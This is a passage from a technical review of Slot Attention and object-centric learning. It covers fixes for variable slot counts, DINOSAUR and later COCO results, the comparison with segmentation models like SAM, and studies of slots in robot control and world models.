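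Training models to predict how a scene looks from another camera position, instead of rebuilding the view they were given, helped more. One of these models was OSRT, a 3D scene model that uses Slot Attention and whose paper Greff also co-wrote. With this task, recall fell noticeably only at extremes such as 48 slots for scenes that needed five. Zimmermann and colleagues suspect that splitting an object doesn't help with this task, because its parts always change view together. Box hints also reduced the problem in SAVi but did not remove it.

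### Fixes from 2025 and 2026

Three later methods let the number of slots vary from image to image. They were tested on COCO and PASCAL VOC, collections of everyday photographs in which the number of objects varies widely.

*MetaSlot* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) removes duplicate slots. It keeps a list of 512 typical slot vectors, matches each slot to the nearest one, and drops any slot whose match is already taken. The remaining slots then go through Slot Attention again. On COCO, this raised FG-ARI from 38.6% with plain Slot Attention to 40.3%.

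Ouyang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *QASA*, start with many slots and rate each one by how much of its attention falls on patches where its attention is stronger than any other slot's. During training, the decoder uses the best-rated slots, added one by one until they cover 80% of the image. QASA reached an mBO of 36.7% on COCO, against 35.0% for SPOT, a strong model with a fixed number of slots. It had no such advantage on MOVi-C and MOVi-E, which Ouyang and colleagues attribute to the narrower range of object counts in synthetic scenes, where a well-chosen fixed number of slots already works.

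Slots that attend to the same region can also be merged. In *When Slots Compete*, Chatzisavvas, Rigas and colleagues (2026) replace two heavily overlapping slots with their weighted average. On PASCAL VOC, this raised the mBO of DINOSAUR, a Slot Attention model that reconstructs self-supervised features, from 44.0% to 47.8%. Merging slots only at test time, without retraining, gave 46.0%.

The three results are for different scores, datasets and base models, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The improvements are small, about two to four points, and every mBO here is still below 50%.

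### Slot Attention as a standard part

In 2025 Liu and colleagues described Slot Attention as "the most influential and widely adopted" method in object-centric learning. Later models generally keep the competition between slots and replace the parts around it. Many use a large pretrained encoder such as DINO instead of the small convolutional one. Some reconstruct flow, depth or self-supervised features. Some decoders are Transformers, and others are diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. The starting slots may come from hints, as in SAVi, or from stored examples, as in MetaSlot.

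After SAVi++, Greff also published on a wider range of topics. dblp lists him as a co-author of three papers from 2023 conferences and workshops. SlotFormer uses object-centric models to simulate how a scene will change, AudioSlots is a slot-based model for separating sounds, and PaLM-E is a language model for robots that also takes in data other than text. PaLM-E has 22 authors, so Greff's name on it is weak evidence that slots were important to the system.

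## Natural images, practical tasks and the case against slots

The original version of Slot Attention, which is trained to reconstruct pixels, does not find objects in everyday photographs. In *Benchmarking and Analysis of Unsupervised Object Segmentation from Real-world Single Images* (2023), the extended version of a 2022 paper, Yang and Yang trained more than 200 models from scratch using four methods, including Slot Attention and Greff's IODINE. The models did very well on simple synthetic images but failed on real ones such as those in COCO.

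To find out why, Yang and Yang measured seven properties of the images. Four describe the objects: how much the brightness varies within an object, how far its outline departs from a simple convex shape, how similar the objects' colours are, and how much the objects differ in size. The other three describe the background's texture, its outline and how closely its colours match those of the objects. They then tested altered versions of the real images and concluded that the appearance and shape of both the objects and the background contributed to the failure. They recommended building stronger assumptions about objects into the networks.

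### Changing the reconstruction target

In *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning*, Seitzer, Horn and colleagues (2022) blame the reconstruction target. As with the textured synthetic objects, reconstructing pixels rewards a model for grouping by colour instead of by object. Locatello, the first author of the Slot Attention paper, is a co-author.

Their model, DINOSAUR, reconstructs self-supervised features instead. A frozen DINO network divides the photograph into patches and computes a feature vector for each. Slot Attention groups the encoded patches, a decoder turns the slots into predicted features $y$, and training minimises $\|y-h\|^2$, where $h$ stands for the DINO features. These features tend to be similar across an object even where its colours differ, as they can be for the black and white parts of a cow.

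The pixel-trained models might also have failed because their encoders were too weak, so Seitzer and colleagues varied the encoder and the target separately. With pixels as the target, a ResNet (a type of convolutional network) gave meaningless groupings on COCO. When the team used a vision Transformer instead, training broke down from random weights, and starting from DINO's weights produced striped masks, whether the team froze the encoder or kept training it.

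With DINO features as the target, even a ResNet trained from scratch found objects. It did about as well as the pretrained Transformer, with an FG-ARI of 40.9 ± 0.2% on COCO. Features from three other self-supervised networks also worked as targets, with scores from 37.7% to 40.7%. The main problem was therefore the earlier target, and a better encoder could not make up for it.

The new target brings in outside knowledge, because the networks that supplied the features had trained on ImageNet, where a typical photograph shows one main object. Yang and Yang therefore treat DINOSAUR separately from models trained from scratch. DINOSAUR learned to find objects without anyone outlining them for it, but it didn't learn this from COCO alone.

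### Current results on COCO

DINOSAUR often put similar objects, such as several people, into one slot. How often this happens depends partly on the decoder. A small MLP that decodes each slot separately separates individual objects better, while a Transformer that decodes all slots together produces tighter masks but tends to merge objects of the same kind.

Later models still merge similar objects. In *MUFASA*, Bock, Schüßler and colleagues (2026) apply Slot Attention separately to each of the last four layers of a DINO vision Transformer. They match the resulting slots across layers by how much their masks overlap, then fuse each matched group into one slot. Adding this to SPOT gives SPOT-M, which uses seven slots on COCO.

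The table compares it with earlier models. Class mBO treats all objects of one kind in a picture as a single region, so merging two people does not lower the score. The GLASS scores come from a comparison in *Slot-RAE* (Chapin, Dellandrea and Chen, 2026).

| Model on COCO | FG-ARI (%) | mBO, individual objects (%) | mBO, classes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot Attention, pixel target | 21.4 | 17.2 | 19.2 |
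| DINOSAUR, ResNet encoder and MLP decoder | 40.9 | 27.9 | 31.1 |
| DINOSAUR, Transformer decoder | 34.1 | 31.6 | 39.7 |
| SPOT | 37.8 | 34.7 | 44.3 |
| SPOT-M | 35.6 | 34.8 | 45.5 |
| GLASS | no score | 40.6 | 48.5 |

SPOT-M beats SPOT by only 0.1 points on individual objects, which is within the variation between runs, and has a lower FG-ARI. Both models score about ten points higher on classes than on individual objects, as one would expect if they merge objects of the same kind. Bock and colleagues say this is a general problem in object-centric learning.

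GLASS has the highest mBO, but it uses a captioning model and builds on Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on captioned pictures. Ouyang and colleagues reported 36.7% for QASA, the best recent score on individual objects for a method without help from text. That is about twice the score of pixel-trained Slot Attention, but the predicted masks still match the objects only loosely.

### The case for using segmentation models instead

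Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, argue that segmentation models already separate objects much better than slot models do. They tested High-Quality Entity Segmentation (HQES) and Segment Anything (SAM), which outline objects without naming them. Neither had been trained on MOVi. On the crowded scenes of MOVi-E, HQES reached an mBO of 63.8% and SAM 69.7%, while the best slot model, FT-DINOSAUR, a fine-tuned version of DINOSAUR, reached 29.9%. The gap in FG-ARI was smaller, with HQES at 87.2% and FT-DINOSAUR at 71.1%, so much of the advantage lies in how tightly the masks fit.

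Rubinstein and colleagues then asked what good masks are useful for. An image classifier may recognise a polar bear partly by the snow around it and do worse when the bear stands on dirt. Their test, OCCAM, tries to remove such misleading backgrounds:

1. HQES or FT-DINOSAUR divides the picture into masks.
2. For each mask, OCCAM greys out everything else, crops the picture to the mask and enlarges the result.
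3. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, classifies each cut-out.
4. A selection rule picks one cut-out as the foreground object, and CLIP's classification of it is the final answer.

The results depend heavily on how step 4 picks a cut-out. One rule picks the cut-out on which a group of five CLIP models is most certain. The other picks the cut-out for which CLIP assigns the highest probability to the *correct* label, which nobody would know in practice. Here are both rules' results on four sets of images with misleading backgrounds or neighbouring objects. The scores for Waterbirds and UrbanCars are accuracy on the worst-performing group of images, and the other two are overall accuracy.

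| Input to CLIP | Waterbirds (%) | ImageNet-9 (%) | ImageNet-D (%) | UrbanCars (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 83.6 | 91.9 | 17.6 | 87.2 |
| FT-DINOSAUR masks, chosen by certainty | 83.8 | 84.0 | 52.4 | 95.2 |
| HQES masks, chosen by certainty | 86.8 | 88.6 | 60.4 | 95.2 |
| FT-DINOSAUR masks, chosen by correct label | 92.1 | 93.8 | 57.7 | 98.4 |
| HQES masks, chosen by correct label | 96.0 | 95.2 | 68.0 | 100.0 |

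The paper's headline results, including the 100% on UrbanCars, come from the rule that uses the correct label. Rubinstein and colleagues say this rule is meant for measuring the masks, not for real use. Without the label, HQES masks still helped on three of the four sets, especially ImageNet-D, but made CLIP worse on ImageNet-9. HQES also matched or beat FT-DINOSAUR on every set. Better masks therefore help classification, but OCCAM has not solved the problem of misleading backgrounds because it still needs a reliable way to choose the right object.

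One objection is that the comparison was unequal. HQES learned from about 151,000 images with annotated masks and SAM from 11 million, while the slot models had no masks to learn from. This matters for Greff's question of how a network could learn about objects without labels, because the success of a model trained on masks doesn't show how to learn without them. It makes no difference to someone who just wants to cut objects out of ordinary pictures.

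Rubinstein and colleagues respond that object-centric learning doesn't need to avoid supervision. They point out that infants learn from motion and depth, not just still images. That is a good argument for models such as SAVi++, which learn from those cues, but a weaker one for SAM, which learns from object outlines that infants don't get.

DINOSAUR had mixed results against methods that use neither slots nor human annotations, which make a fairer comparison. Seitzer and colleagues found that it located at least one object correctly in 67.2% of COCO images, compared with 58.8% for TokenCut. On a PASCAL VOC test that also required grouping objects into classes, DINOSAUR scored 37.2% and COMUS scored 50.0%, though COMUS had the advantage of an extra stage that trains a segmentation network.

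### Robots that learn from demonstrations

Rubinstein and colleagues also complain that researchers have long promised, with little evidence, that object-centric learning would bring practical benefits such as learning from fewer examples. Robotics research has since provided some evidence, though more on coping with unfamiliar scenes than on learning from fewer examples. In *Is an object-centric representation beneficial for robotic manipulation?*, Chapin, Dellandrea and Chen (2025) compared a slot method with several whole-image representations in simulation and found that slots helped in complex scenes where the others tended to fail.

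In a larger study from January 2026, *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features*, Chapin, Machado and colleagues trained robot controllers to imitate recorded demonstrations. They kept the image networks frozen, so the controllers differed mainly in how they received the image. The most direct comparison is between 196 patch features from DINOv2, a newer version of DINO, and ten slots that a modified DINOSAUR extracted from the same network. After training, the team added unfamiliar objects to the scene as distractors, or changed its textures or lighting. The table gives success rates in percent for MetaWorld, a set of simulated table-top tasks, and for a real robot arm.

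| Image representation | MetaWorld: distractors | MetaWorld: textures | MetaWorld: lighting | Real arm: distractors | Real arm: textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 patches | 39 | 27 | 52 | 6 | 8 |
| Slots, trained on COCO | 21 | 48 | 71 | 27 | 29 |
| Slots, trained on robot videos | 46 | 36 | 65 | 37 | 44 |

Slots clearly helped when textures or lighting changed. The real-arm results come from 48 attempts per condition, so 27% against 6% means about 13 successes against 3. With distractors, COCO-trained slots did better than patches on the real arm but worse in MetaWorld. Theia, a model that combines several pretrained vision networks, did best there, at 65%.

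Chapin and colleagues traced the trouble in MetaWorld to merging, in which a scene had too many objects for the slots and features of the distractors ended up in the slots for the gripper or the target. They then varied the number of slots in the robot-trained model and trained a new controller each time. With 20 slots, success among distractors rose to 60%, but success in unchanged scenes fell from 76% to about 61%, possibly because the model now split useful objects into parts. Zimmermann and colleagues had found the same trade-off in masks, and here it appeared in task success as well.

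The study also tested the alternative that Rubinstein and colleagues recommend, using SAM to separate the objects and DINOv2 to describe them. The controller failed to learn the tasks, but the team had withheld the objects' coordinates from it, and an object is hard to grasp without knowing its location. Unstable masks and slow processing were also problems, but the test doesn't show that slots are better than a well-designed system built on SAM.

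Li, Chapin and colleagues (2026), in *More Structure, Not More Capacity*, tested unfamiliar positions instead of unfamiliar appearances. A simulated arm had to pick up a cube and carry it to a target, with both in places it had not encountered in training. The controller succeeded in 55.0 ± 2.9% of attempts with seven frozen SPOT slots per camera, compared with 32.6 ± 1.5% with a single DINO vector per camera and 31.7 ± 3.0% with 16 patch features per camera. Giving the controller more vectors didn't help on its own. A version with all 196 patches per camera reached only 1.0%, but that result isn't comparable because memory limits restricted it to one frame and one action at a time.

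On a second task, stacking one cube on another, the same slot-based system succeeded only 5.3 ± 2.2% of the time. In 144 of 200 attempts, the arm never grasped the cube. Li and colleagues attribute the failures to the arm blocking the camera's view, since SPOT processes each frame separately and keeps no information from earlier frames about a hidden object. They suggest carrying slots from frame to frame, as SAVi++ does.

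Both 2026 studies found a clear benefit from adding slots to frozen features. The studies share two authors, Chapin and Chen, so they aren't fully independent. The slot modules were also trained on extra images, from COCO or robot videos, after the underlying DINO network was finished, so some of the benefit could come from that training and not from the slots.

### World models and planning

A world model is a network that predicts how a scene will change, often in response to an action. A robot can use one to try out possible actions before it moves. Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026), in *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, tested whether better slots lead to better plans. They used PushT, a simulated task in which a disc pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. The team took slots from SlotContrast, a video model, at different stages of its training, then trained the same type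 of world model on each set of slots.

Planning success rose with slot quality (correlations of 0.96 for FG-ARI and 0.94 for mBO) and levelled off once the masks were good. This is unusually direct evidence that mask scores can predict usefulness. But other properties of the slots probably also improved during training, so the correlation doesn't prove that better masks caused the improvement in planning.

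Planning could also work well with poor masks. The VideoSAUR model's slots broke objects apart and mixed them with the background, yet planning with them succeeded 74.7% of the time, compared with 84.7% for SlotContrast. VideoSAUR's rate rose to 85.3% after the team gave the world model the robot's own position and trained it to predict hidden slots from the visible ones.

Nazirjonov and colleagues then changed the colours, sizes and shapes in the scene. The slot-based world model was the most robust when objects changed in appearance, but DINO-WM, which predicts DINOv2 patch features without slots, came close. LeWM, which is trained from scratch and represents the whole image as one vector, did much worse. Every model failed when the objects changed shape, since a new shape moves differently when pushed. The team concludes that pretrained features account for much of the robustness.

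This seems to conflict with the robot studies, where slots did much better than patches from the same or a similar network. The tasks may explain the difference. A controller that imitates demonstrations has to learn which parts of an image matter, and slots may make that easier. DINO-WM's planner only has to compare a predicted scene with the goal, and PushT contains so few objects that the team used four slots. No one has yet compared slots and patches on both kinds of task with the same features.

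### Mask scores and task scores

Mask scores do not measure whether an object matters for the task. In a second simulated task, where an arm moves a cube, Nazirjonov and colleagues found that the large, easily segmented arm dominated the scores while the small cube barely affected them. Slot quality was therefore a poor predictor of planning success in that task.

Task scores measure whether the whole system reaches its goal, so they depend on more than the slots. In the cube-carrying task, Li and colleagues raised success from 31.0% to 55.0% by giving the controller the target's position in each camera image, without changing the slots. Using slots instead of a single DINO vector produced a gain of about the same size. A blocked camera can also lower the score. A fair test of slots has to keep everything else the same, as the best of these comparisons try to do.

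### Attention without competition

In *STARWM*, Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2026) built a world model without competition between slots. It still uses a small set of vectors to gather features from an image, but normalises their attention over image positions, as ordinary attention does.

Two training signals guide the attention. One rewards the model for inferring the action from the change between two frames, which favours the parts of the image that the robot controls. The other favours features that stay similar from one frame to the next. Reconstruction still trains the model to record what the selected regions look like, but it cannot influence where the attention goes. Zhang and colleagues argue that pixel reconstruction draws Slot Attention towards large or complex backgrounds. Seitzer and colleagues had made a similar diagnosis in 2022.

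StarWM was tested on six simulated control tasks with distracting videos in the background. It did best on five of them when the video frames came in random order. Letting reconstruction influence the attention made performance collapse. When the videos played in their normal order, R2-Dreamer, a rival model without reconstruction, led on most tasks, because a smoothly changing background also satisfies StarWM's second signal.

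StarWM also tended to lose things that matter but that the robot doesn't directly control. In a task where a cup has to catch a ball on a string, it scored only 98 with random backgrounds and 114 with normal videos. Adding the task's reward as a third signal raised both scores to about 300.

StarWM shows that a model can ignore a distracting background without competition between slots, but its main experiments include no slot-based model and mostly involve a single moving body. Zhang and colleagues report only preliminary tests with several objects, where competition should matter most.
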